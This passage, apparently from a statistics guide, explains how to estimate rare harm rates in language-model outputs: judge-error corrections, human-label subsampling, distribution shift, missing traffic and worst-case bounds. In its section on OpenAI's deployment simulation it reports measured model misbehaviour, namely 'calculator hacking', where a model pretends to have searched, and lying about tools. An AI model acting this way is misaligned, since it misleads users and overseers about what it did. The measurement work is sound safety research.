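Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. The developer estimates s and f from a validation sample, in which people label the same responses as the judge. If this sample is independent of the main one, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

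[Var(q̂) + (1 − P)²·Var(f̂) + P²·Var(ŝ)] / (s − f)²

Lee and colleagues use binomial variances for the three terms, but a developer with clustered data can substitute variances that account for clustering. The denominator, s − f, is smaller for weaker judges, which magnifies errors in the numerator. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a case in which s − f was about 0.44, so dividing by it more than doubled every error in the numerator.

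In the example, s − f is 0.895, so the judge is not weak in this sense. The difficulty is the false-positive rate. If the developer estimates it from 2,000 harmless responses, its standard error is

√(0.005 × 0.995/2,000) ≈ 0.16 percentage points

which is larger than the true harm rate of 0.1%. Suppose the judge has also labelled 100,000 independent responses, and the validation sample includes 100 harmful ones. After division by 0.895, the measured rate contributes 0.027 points to the standard error, the sensitivity 0.003 and the false-positive rate 0.176. The total is about 0.18 points, for an interval of −0.25% to 0.45%.

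The estimate itself will be negative about 30% of the time. The developer expects ten false flags among the 2,000 harmless responses, but if there are 12 or more, f̂ exceeds the measured rate of 0.59%.

Published corrections have also produced impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the judge's specificity (one minus its false-positive rate) from only three labels on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%, and 28 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 100%.

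A standard error of 0.02 points would require about 155,000 harmless validation responses. People could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling 25,000 random responses. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition under which a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of model responses. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

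The interval that corrects for the judge's errors adds a few artificial observations to each count to perform better in small samples. In 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates, its coverage was close to 95%, whereas the uncorrected interval's coverage was near zero at most rates. The lowest true rate above zero was 5%, so the simulations did not test the interval on rare harms.

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the validation labels between harmless and harmful responses. Here it would assign about 38 harmless responses for every harmful one, but it uses the measured rate in place of the true one. Minimising their variance formula with the true rate gives about 235 to one. Under either ratio, almost all of the validation labels should go to harmless responses, which are easy to find.

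### One joint variance

The formula above assumes that the main and validation samples are independent. Binder's method does not need this assumption, because it works for any estimates that solve a set of equations. Let j_k be the judge's label, y_k the human label, w_k the weight in the main sample and v_k the weight in the validation sample, which is zero for responses outside it. The developer stacks four equations:

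Σ w_k (j_k − q) = 0

Σ v_k (1 − y_k)(j_k − f) = 0

Σ v_k y_k (j_k − s) = 0

q − f − P(s − f) = 0

Linearising them together gives

P̂ − P ≈ [(q̂ − q) − (1 − P)(f̂ − f) − P(ŝ − s)] / (s − f)

Each of the three errors is a weighted sum over responses, so the developer can add up the contributions within each primary sampling unit, as for an ordinary harm rate. Unit i gets the value

z_i = [A_i − (1 − P̂)·F_i − P̂·S_i] / (ŝ − f̂)

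where

- A_i = Σ w_k(j_k − q̂) / Σ w_k
- F_i = Σ v_k(1 − y_k)(j_k − f̂) / Σ v_k(1 − y_k)
- S_i = Σ v_k y_k(j_k − ŝ) / Σ v_k y_k

As before, the upper sums cover only unit i. The usual between-unit formula then gives one variance that includes all three sources of error and every correlation between them.

If the validation responses come from separate conversations, the developer can treat the two samples as two strata. The earlier formula then applies, with a clustered variance for each term.

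If both samples come from the same conversations, the errors partly cancel. A conversation about a crime novel might lead the judge to flag several harmless responses. This raises the measured rate q̂, but it also raises f̂, which the correction subtracts. Treating the samples as independent then usually makes the standard error too large.

The formula for separate samples overstates the standard error most when people label every response in the main sample. The corrected rate then equals the share of responses that people labelled harmful. With 20,000 independent responses and a harm rate of 0.1%, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.022 percentage points, but the formula gives 0.083.

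A bootstrap has to preserve any dependence between the validation data and the sample used to measure the rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge to estimate how often reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. Each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds resamples 82 papers to get a new measured rate, then draws the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately from binomial distributions based on 70 and 94 validation pairs. This accounts for clustering in the measured rate but treats the validation pairs as independent of one another and of the papers. If the validation pairs came from the same papers, resampling them along with the papers would be safer.

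### Correlated mistakes

Clustering within the validation sample can make the false-positive rate even less certain. If the 2,000 harmless responses came from 200 conversations with ten responses each, and the judge's false flags had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the standard error of f̂ would rise from 0.16 to 0.37 percentage points.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tests intervals for this situation. Its simulated population has 2,000 people with 60 texts each, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on average, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. For samples of 20 people with about 30 texts each, coverage was 93.0% for a version of the Wilson interval that used the effective sample size, and 94.7% when it also adjusted for the number of people. Coverage was only 91.7% for a cluster bootstrap, even with artificial observations added to stabilise it.

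The judge's sensitivity is estimated only from the harmful responses in the validation sample, and the number of conversations they come from matters as much as the number of responses. A validation sample of thousands of responses may contain only three conversations with confirmed harm.

Repeating a judge's classifications does not replace validating them. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, seven models checked 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times each, under three sets of instructions. The paper then used a latent class model to try to infer each judge's error rates without human labels. This model treats the true label as unknown and the repeated judgments as noisy measurements of it.

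The standard version assumes that a judge's repeated mistakes on an item are independent. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers missed the value computed from human labels in all 42 settings. It also underestimated the total error rate in all 42, because a judge that is consistently wrong looks like one that is consistently right. A beta-binomial version that allows for correlation had about 90% coverage on the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and ten ratings per item, its coverage for the share of correct answers was only 44%.

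Human labels for a small share of the items can reduce the error that the judge introduces. In the 35 settings where the judge accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, revealing the true label for 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the labeled items were chosen to include right and wrong answers in representative proportions.

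### Human labels on a random subsample

A developer who can pay for human labels has an alternative to estimating the judge's error rates. The judge labels every response in the sample, and people label a random subsample of them. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. Let R_k be 1 if a person labels response k and 0 otherwise, and let π_k be the probability of that. Each response gets the value

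e_k = λj_k + (R_k/π_k)(y_k − λj_k)

and the estimated harm rate is Σw_k e_k / Σw_k. The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Averaged over the random choice of the subsample, e_k equals the human label y_k for any fixed λ, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) sets λ to 1 when estimating an average. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to the value that minimises the variance. Design-based supervised learning (Egami et al., 2023) also relies on choosing at random which outputs humans label, and it extends the correction to regressions.

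The only change needed in the linearised standard error is to replace y_k with e_k. The result includes the noise from choosing the subsample, provided the choices in different conversations are independent.

The table shows how much the use of the human labels matters for the example judge. It assumes 10,000 human labels, independent responses and a practically unlimited supply of judge labels.

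| Use of the 10,000 human labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Validation sample for the Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.079 |
| Random subsample, λ = 1 | 0.071 |
| Random subsample without the judge | 0.032 |
| Random subsample, best λ | 0.029 |
| Strata by the judge's label, in proportion to traffic | 0.029 |
| Strata by the judge's label, Neyman allocation | 0.012 |

Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 is much less precise than ignoring the judge, because it adds the noise of all the false flags. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) shows that this can happen in general, while in large samples PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone. The best λ here is about 0.15, roughly the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

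Even with the best λ, the judge helps very little in the example. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlimited judge labels reduce the variance by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. This limit is only 14% in the example, but it would be 84% for the same judge if 10% of responses were harmful.

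The judge is much more useful for deciding which responses people should label. Neyman allocation would assign about 1,750 of the labels to flagged responses, although the judge flags only 0.6% of traffic. The remaining 8,250 would go to unflagged responses, where about one in 10,000 is harmful. About 44% of samples of this size would contain no missed harm. In those cases, the developer would typically report a rate of 0.09% with an interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.10%, which doesn't account for harm that the judge misses. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.036% for the harm rate among unflagged responses, so the missed harm could add about 40% to the estimate.

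### Strata, corrections and confident judges

With more than two strata, the developer can both stratify and correct. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, write the combined estimate as

Σ_h W_h [ȳ_h + b_h(J̄_h − j̄_h)]

where W_h is the stratum's share of the responses, ȳ_h is the average human label in the subsample, J̄_h and j̄_h are the judge's average scores in the whole stratum and in the subsample, and b_h plays the role of λ. If the strata are the judge's yes-or-no labels, J̄_h and j̄_h are equal and the correction does nothing.

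The correction adds little even when the judge gives detailed scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues used three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems, with human labels on a quarter of the items. After they divided each group of items into ten strata by score, the best possible correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3%.

Using the judge's confidence to decide where to label was riskier. Across the 19 systems, the mean squared error ranged from 50% lower to 72% higher than with proportional sampling. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the highest-scoring answers, so the method gave them five labels instead of 25, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Harm-rate estimates could have the same problem if the judge confidently passes some kind of harmful output as safe.

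Using a pilot to set the allocation can also lower the interval's coverage. When Liu, Zou and colleagues let pilot labels influence the later sample and then pooled all the labels, their nominal 95% intervals covered the true score only 88% to 94% of the time. A developer can avoid this by fixing the allocation in advance.

Shen and colleagues estimate the harm rate and both of the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled data. They tested this on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, using a Llama 3.3 70B judge to label responses from the small model Alpaca-7B. The restriction lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Applying it separately to strata based on the judge's confidence lowered the error by more than 30% when there were few human labels.

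These gains come with some bias, which more data does not remove if the limits are wrong. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, errors in the assumed false-positive rate matter most. At a harm rate of 0.1%, such an error causes about 1,000 times as much bias as an equal error in sensitivity. With plentiful judge labels, setting the false-positive rate 0.1 percentage points too high would lower the estimate by about 0.11 percentage points, which is more than the harm rate itself. The paper's main results also concern mean squared error rather than coverage, so the method seems better suited to point estimates than to intervals for rare harms.

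### Missing human labels

The subsample method requires a random choice of responses, but people may skip some, perhaps because a response is disturbing or in a language they don't know. The developer then has to estimate π_k as well. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) uses a doubly robust estimator for this problem. The estimator has the same form as the average of e_k, with a predicted label μ̂_k in place of λj_k. It is consistent if either the predictions or the estimates of π_k are right, as long as the recorded characteristics of a response explain why its label is missing.

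The variance of the doubly robust estimates is calculated from the sum of the estimated values within each cluster, much as the linearised standard error is. The test used 9,808 conversation trees from OpenAssistant, with 81,937 messages that volunteers had rated for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. Some ratings were hidden, with a probability that depended on the message's content. Intervals from the remaining ratings alone missed the true averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer, but for humour the interval that assumed independent messages still missed the true average, while the clustered interval contained it.

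In simulations with 10,000 observations in clusters of 100, the mean squared error was about 0.06 if either model was right and 2.6 if both were wrong. A developer who chooses the subsample at random and gets a label for every chosen response knows π_k exactly, so this protection holds even if the judge is poor.

None of these methods corrects errors in the human labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. Labellers should work without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this could bias the human labels towards the judge's.

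### Judges whose accuracy shifts

The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the validation sample to have a different harm rate from the traffic. *Causal Judge Evaluation* found that the correction's bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points when the share of positive cases differed between the two samples, whereas the paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's scores, was off by up to 14 points. A developer can therefore add known harmful responses to the validation sample, provided the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. A change in topics can alter both rates.

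Suppose the judge wrongly flags 4.1% of harmless responses on sensitive topics and 0.1% of other harmless responses. If sensitive topics make up 10% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 0.5%. If their share rises to 12%, the overall rate becomes 0.58%. A developer who still used the 0.5% figure would estimate a harm rate of 0.19%, although the true rate had stayed at 0.1%.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of shift between populations. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes the first kind, in which the share of harmful responses changes but harmful and harmless responses each look the same as before. In the second, covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input is harmful does not. A change in topics is closer to covariate shift.

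*Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper et al., 2026) shows that knowing a judge's error rates does not prevent bias under covariate shift, and proposes multicalibration instead. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the responses it scores at 0.2 are harmful. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within groups defined by features of the input, such as topic or language. The judge's average score is then an unbiased estimate of the harm rate for any mix of those groups.

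In a simulation by Linder and colleagues, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift between populations, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias in estimates of employment across US states and in a language model's classification of political texts from four countries. They caution that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the populations may differ. This would be expensive for rare harms, because each topic would need enough human labels to calibrate very low scores.

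If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the estimated difference between their harm rates is (q̂_A − q̂_B)/(ŝ − f̂), and the error in f̂ almost cancels. With a million judged responses per model, the developer could measure a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% with a standard error of about 0.012 points, even though the standard error of each rate alone would be about 0.18 points. But the judge's error rates may change with a new model's style. A false-positive rate 0.05 points higher for one model would create a false difference about as large as the real one.

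*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore treats reusing Rogan–Gladen validation data across models as an assumption about the judge. PPI++ avoids this assumption by using human labels on each model's own responses. Validating the judge separately for each model also avoids it, but loses the cancellation. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) validated the judge separately for two experimental conditions, using 48 responses from each. The correction reduced the measured difference between the conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, and the interval included zero.

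## When the frame is incomplete or the weights are unknown

The standard errors described so far assume a probability sample. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), defines one as a selection "with a known non-zero probability from a known frame". If some responses have zero or unknown probability of entering the sample, the estimate can be biased. If it is, the linearised standard error measures the estimate's spread around the wrong value.

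Wu (2022) points out in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* that even probability samples are usually unrepresentative, but statisticians can correct them because the inclusion probabilities are known. When those probabilities are unknown, correcting the sample requires extra information about the target population.

### How responses fall outside the sample

Developers often exclude traffic for privacy or technical reasons. For the simulation described below, OpenAI left out users who do not allow their data to be used to improve models, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, employee accounts, the API (which other companies' software uses) and the coding tool Codex. It also left out conversations with file attachments, which its pipeline could not process. Units can also drop out by accident. Qiu's design for SWE-bench required five tasks from each repository, which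 excluded two small repositories.

User reports and red-team finds have unknown inclusion probabilities. Pfeffermann and Sverchkov write in *Use of nonprobability samples for official statistics, state of the art* that "no selection probabilities exist" for such samples. Suppose users report 2,000 of the 10 million responses in a log and reviewers confirm that 1,200 of them are harmful. The resulting 60% is the share of reported responses that are harmful, and it can't be used as the harm rate for the whole log because the number of unreported harmful responses is unknown. The reports prove that at least 0.012% of the log was harmful, but they give no upper limit.

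Weights can also go out of date. In the earlier two-stratum example, flagged prompts made up 5% of traffic and the weighted harm rate was 1.95%. If the 5% came from last month's log and the share has since risen to 8%, the right estimate is 2.52%. The standard error does not reflect this error, because the formula treats the strata's shares as known. A new model can cause the same problem if people start using it for riskier tasks.

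When an attack spreads between users, the clusters are not independent, so the standard error can be wrong even if the weights are right. Suppose that the harm rate is 0.1% in nine weeks out of ten, and 0.6% in the tenth because a jailbreak template is circulating online. The long-run rate is 0.15%, and weekly rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. A developer who labels 200,000 random responses from one of the 0.1% weeks would calculate a standard error of about 0.007 points. That is correct for the week's log, since the responses are drawn independently however the template spread. As a standard error for the long-run rate, it is about 20 times too small, because the developer has sampled only one week. Clustering by user would not fix this, because the template affects many users at once.

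### Benchmark prompts and ordinary traffic

Most safety benchmarks consist of prompts that researchers wrote or selected for their difficulty, so the prompts have no inclusion probabilities with respect to real traffic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, for example, describes error rates on a set of difficult production conversations as "not representative of average production traffic".

Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison used two measures of similarity, one based on word frequencies and the other on a neural network's representation of meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, while the averages between benchmark prompts and real queries were 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks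 together also did not cover the space of prompts. On two measures of the distance between distributions, they were about as far from each other as from ordinary traffic.

These figures are hard to convert into an error in a harm rate. Ordinary queries are varied and probably don't resemble one another much either, so some of the gap reflects how narrow the benchmarks are. Two sets of prompts can also differ greatly in wording and still produce similar harm rates. Kaur adds that LMSYS-Chat-1M covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks might be close to real attacks, as their designers intend, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check.

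Kaur's logical argument does not depend on the measurements. Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of real ones. Suppose all harm comes from one type of prompt that is very rare under Q and very common under P. Thousands of test prompts could then produce no harm even though the model is harmful most of the time in use. Finding no harm under Q therefore puts no upper bound on the harm rate under P without an assumption that links the two distributions.

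### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by drawing its test prompts from real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, it had each new model answer a uniform sample of user turns from recent conversations. A judge labelled the responses by kind of misbehaviour, and the share with each label was the forecast for that category. After release, OpenAI applied the same judge to the new model's real responses and compared the observed rates with the forecasts.

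The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories, some for disallowed content and others for behaviour such as lying about tools. Its error bars are binomial standard errors.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the production results. When the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for tests on deliberately difficult prompts.

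The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it beat this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the preregistered measure was slightly worse. Its advantage was mostly in categories whose rates changed substantially. It had the smaller error in eight of those 11 categories.

The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been closer.

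With about 700,000 responses, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 means roughly 246 cases and a binomial standard error of 2.2 per 100,000. The forecast missed by 33.5 per 100,000, or about 15 standard errors. The forecast's own sampling error is only about 0.9 per 100,000 if it used 200,000 responses, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study. Including it still leaves a miss of about 14 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

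The same calculation shows that sampling error was too small to explain the misses in many categories. If every forecast used 200,000 responses, nine of the 20 missed by more than 1.96 combined standard errors, whereas chance alone would produce about one such miss.

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Actual per 100,000 | Ratio | Miss in combined standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
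| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 14 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 19 |

The forecast for fabricated facts was within a factor of three, which is good enough for many decisions, but it missed by more standard errors than any other forecast. Binomial intervals are very narrow for common behaviours in large samples, whereas the forecasts' actual errors were multiplicative and depended little on sample size. A developer with a record of such forecasts could use their past errors to set a more realistic interval, for example by dividing and multiplying each forecast by five, though even that interval would have missed the rate of calculator hacking.

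### Where the forecast errors came from

OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Comparing these simulated responses with GPT-5.4's real ones isolates the error from the simulated environment, because the conversations come from the same traffic. Comparing them with GPT-5.4's simulated responses to the older GPT-5.2 conversations isolates the effect of the change in prompts, because the model and environment stay the same.

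The environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. OpenAI suspects this was mainly because it generated the responses with different software from the production system, a problem it says it has since fixed. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error from the environment and the remaining error can partly cancel, so removing one will not improve every forecast.

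In survey terms, a change in prompts is a frame error, because the developer sampled from earlier traffic. The environment error is closer to a measurement error and would have remained even with a perfect frame and correct weights. The binomial standard error does not account for either error.

The prompts also shifted during each deployment. For the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to system prompts contributed. OpenAI drew its prompts from a long window and concluded that using the most recent traffic might have been better.

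Even recent traffic cannot include requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them, so the paper describes its forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution". It also warns that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

### WildChat as a public frame

Outside researchers cannot sample a developer's private log. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, could replace it. WildChat's users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats, which probably excludes many sensitive conversations. The data are also two to three years older than the traffic they are meant to represent, and about two thirds of the sampled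 conversations have at most two user turns.

The predictions were better than these flaws might suggest. Rates measured on about 100,000 WildChat conversations had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its production rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic.

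A factor-of-11 error is still far larger than the sampling error, which would be about 20% for 100,000 conversations and a harm rate of 0.1%. WildChat's predictions were worst in the six categories most related to agents and tool use, where the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Ratios can become huge when a count is close to zero, but the predictions in these categories were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for sampling noise. Conversations from 2023 contain very little agentic work, so reweighting them could not add much.

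### Why more data may not help

A developer might hope that a very large log makes up for some missing traffic. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it often does not. Let R be 1 for a response that enters the data and 0 otherwise, and let ρ_R be the correlation between R and the harm label over the whole population (not the intraclass correlation ρ). If f is the share of the population in the data and σ is the standard deviation of the labels, then

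sample rate − true rate = ρ_R · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample whose labels are correct. Under simple random sampling, ρ_R is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. If people or software decide what enters the data, ρ_R may stay the same as N grows.

Suppose a log has 10 million responses, of which 0.1% are harmful, and the developer may examine only half of them. The harm rate is 0.084% in that half and 0.116% in the other, perhaps because people turn off data sharing before sensitive conversations. This difference makes ρ_R about −0.005. If the developer labels all 5 million available responses, the estimate is 0.016 percentage points too low, while the iid standard error is only 0.0013 percentage points. The error is about 12 standard errors, and the estimate is no more accurate than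 one from a simple random sample of 40,000 responses.

If the log were ten times as large and the harm rate in each half stayed the same, the developer would label 50 million responses. The estimate would still be only as accurate as one from 40,000 randomly sampled responses, but it would miss the true rate by about 39 standard errors. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for this problem, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

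Meng estimated a ρ_R of about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

A correlation this small can still matter, because ρ_R has to be small when harm is rare. With half of the log available and a harm rate of 0.1%, ρ_R cannot go below about −0.032, the value it takes when all of the harm is in the missing half. The developer cannot estimate ρ_R from the available data, because R is 1 for every response in them. Meng suggests judging its likely size from similar cases where the truth later became known, such as past elections. For harm rates, audits that compare an incomplete log with a random sample of all traffic could serve the same purpose.

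### Post-stratification and calibration

The simplest correction is post-stratification, which Qiu applied to programming tasks. When some traffic is missing, this method assumes that the available and missing responses in each group have the same harm rate.

Suppose 10% of traffic is missing. In the available traffic, 10% of responses are on sensitive topics. These have a harm rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 0.05%, so the overall rate is 0.145%. The developer knows from aggregate counts that 40% of the missing traffic is on sensitive topics. Sensitive topics then make up 13% of all traffic, and post-stratification raises the estimate to about 0.174%.

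But people may use temporary chats for the riskiest questions within a topic. If missing responses on sensitive topics were harmful 3% of the time, the true overall rate would be 0.254%, and post-stratification would have corrected only about a quarter of the error. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) cites earlier work showing that conventional weighting can increase the bias when researchers know nothing about why responses are missing.

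Calibration extends this idea to several characteristics at once, such as topic, language and conversation length. The developer adjusts the weights w_k until

Σ w_k x_k = X

where x_k lists the characteristics of response k and X contains their known totals for the target population. If the expected harm label is a linear function x_k′β, the weighted number of harmful responses has expectation Σw_k x_k′β. This equals X′β, the expected number in the population. The argument requires the same β for available and missing traffic. It also needs a linear model that fits reasonably well, which is more doubtful for rare harms that depend on combinations of characteristics.

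### Modelling the inclusion probabilities

Another approach is to estimate each response's inclusion probability and weight the response by its inverse. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) does this using a second sample whose inclusion probabilities are known. This reference sample records the same characteristics as the first, but not the outcome. For example, a developer could have software record the topic, language and length of a random sample of all conversations, including those nobody is allowed to read. Comparing this sample with the available log shows which kinds of conversation the log under-represents.

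Wu lists four assumptions behind the method:

- Once the recorded characteristics are taken into account, inclusion does not depend on the outcome.
- Every unit in the target population has some chance of inclusion.
- Units enter the data independently of one another.
- A suitable reference sample exists.

The assumption about outcomes matters most, and the data cannot test it directly. Wu suggests an indirect check using a variable that is similar to the outcome and recorded in both samples. For a harm rate, that variable might be whether the model refused. The developer would predict refusals from the other characteristics, once in the available log and once in the reference sample. Very different results would suggest that the characteristics do not fully explain which conversations are missing.

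The requirement that every unit have some chance of inclusion fails when a developer removes a whole category. Wu distinguishes this from cases where chance plays a part in who is left out, such as a volunteer survey that recruits visitors to shopping centres. Users who share their data can represent those who don't, provided some users of every kind share and the first assumption holds. But if the developer excludes every conversation with an attachment, no conversation in the data can represent the excluded ones, and Wu says there is "no simple fix". Lack of independence is less serious because it makes the estimated probabilities less precise but does not bias them.

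The linearised standard error can include the uncertainty in the estimated probabilities. As with the judge's error rates, the developer stacks the equation for the harm rate with those for the inclusion model and linearises them together. The resulting variance has one part from the inclusion model and another from the design of the reference sample.

The developer can instead model the outcome, by predicting the probability of harm from the characteristics and averaging the predictions over the reference sample. A doubly robust estimate combines the two models:

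P̂ = Σ_B d_k m_k / Σ_B d_k + Σ_A (y_k − m_k)/π̂_k / Σ_A 1/π̂_k

Here A is the available log, B is the reference sample with weights d_k, m_k is the predicted probability of harm and π̂_k is the estimated inclusion probability. As with missing human labels, the estimate is consistent if either the harm model or the inclusion model is right. *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random* (2026) gets the same protection by combining calibration with modelled probabilities. But neither model helps if harm makes people hide their conversations.

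Double robustness also complicates the standard error. According to Wu, the variance formula usually depends on which of the two models is right, and the developer does not know that. Wu recommends a bootstrap as a practical solution.

### Worst-case bounds

Charles Manski's approach avoids assumptions about the missing traffic altogether. If a share u of responses is missing and the harm rate in the rest is p, the overall rate must lie between

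(1 − u)p and (1 − u)p + u

If 10% of traffic is missing from the frame and the harm rate in the rest is p, the overall rate is between 0.9p, if none of the missing outputs are harmful, and 0.9p + 0.1, if all of them are. When p is 0.1%, it could be anywhere from 0.09% to 10.09%, and labelling more of the available traffic cannot narrow that range.

For rare harms, tiny exclusions matter in the worst case. A sample of 200,000 independent responses with a harm rate of 0.1% gives a 95% interval about 0.028 percentage points wide. If the frame excludes one response in 3,600, the worst-case range is equally wide.

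Dominitz and Manski apply this reasoning to election polls. They propose a total margin of error, defined as the square root of the largest possible mean squared error. It covers both bias and sampling variance. For one 2024 poll, pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, got 1,532 respondents, and reported a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. If we know nothing about how the nonrespondents would vote, the total margin of error is about 49 points.

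Few developers would find a range of 0.09% to 10.09% useful, since its upper end assumes that the model is harmful in every excluded conversation. Dominitz and Manski also consider using partial knowledge to limit what the missing people might answer, and developers can do the same to limit the possible harm rate in the excluded conversations.

| Assumption about the missing 10% | Possible overall rate if p is 0.1% |
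|---|---|
| None | 0.09% to 10.09% |
| At most ten times as harmful as the rest | 0.09% to 0.19% |
| Between half and twice as harmful | 0.095% to 0.11% |
| Equally harmful | 0.1% |

A reader who finds the chosen limit too optimistic can replace it with another. Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint of the range as the estimate, because it minimises the largest possible error. That makes sense for two candidates with similar support, but the midpoint for this harm rate would be 5.09% without any assumptions, and the range is more informative.

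A small random sample of the missing traffic would help much more than any of these adjustments. If privacy rules allow an automated judge to label 1,000 random responses from the excluded 10%, and it correctly finds no harm, the rule of three puts the harm rate in the excluded traffic below about 0.3%. That traffic could then add at most about 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate, instead of 10.

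### Should the developer report a standard error anyway?

Survey researchers have argued over whether to publish a margin of error for samples without known selection probabilities. Langer (2026) quotes AAPOR text that calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". AAPOR changed its position in 2015, and its *Guidance on Reporting Precision for Nonprobability Samples* (2016) lists linearisation as an acceptable method. Under the guidance, researchers must state that they assume the weighted estimates are approximately unbiased, and whether they tried to check this. The guidance says that such samples generally have no sampling design to justify the calculation. It also warns that resampling methods can underestimate the error, because people who choose to take part may be more alike than people in the population as a whole.

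The 2026 version of the AAPOR code allows a report to give measures of precision for these surveys only if it describes in detail the model behind them and how the researchers validated its assumptions. Otherwise the report must say that it gives no measure of precision and explain what this means for the conclusions. For probability samples, the code requires researchers to describe any part of the target population that the design does not cover.

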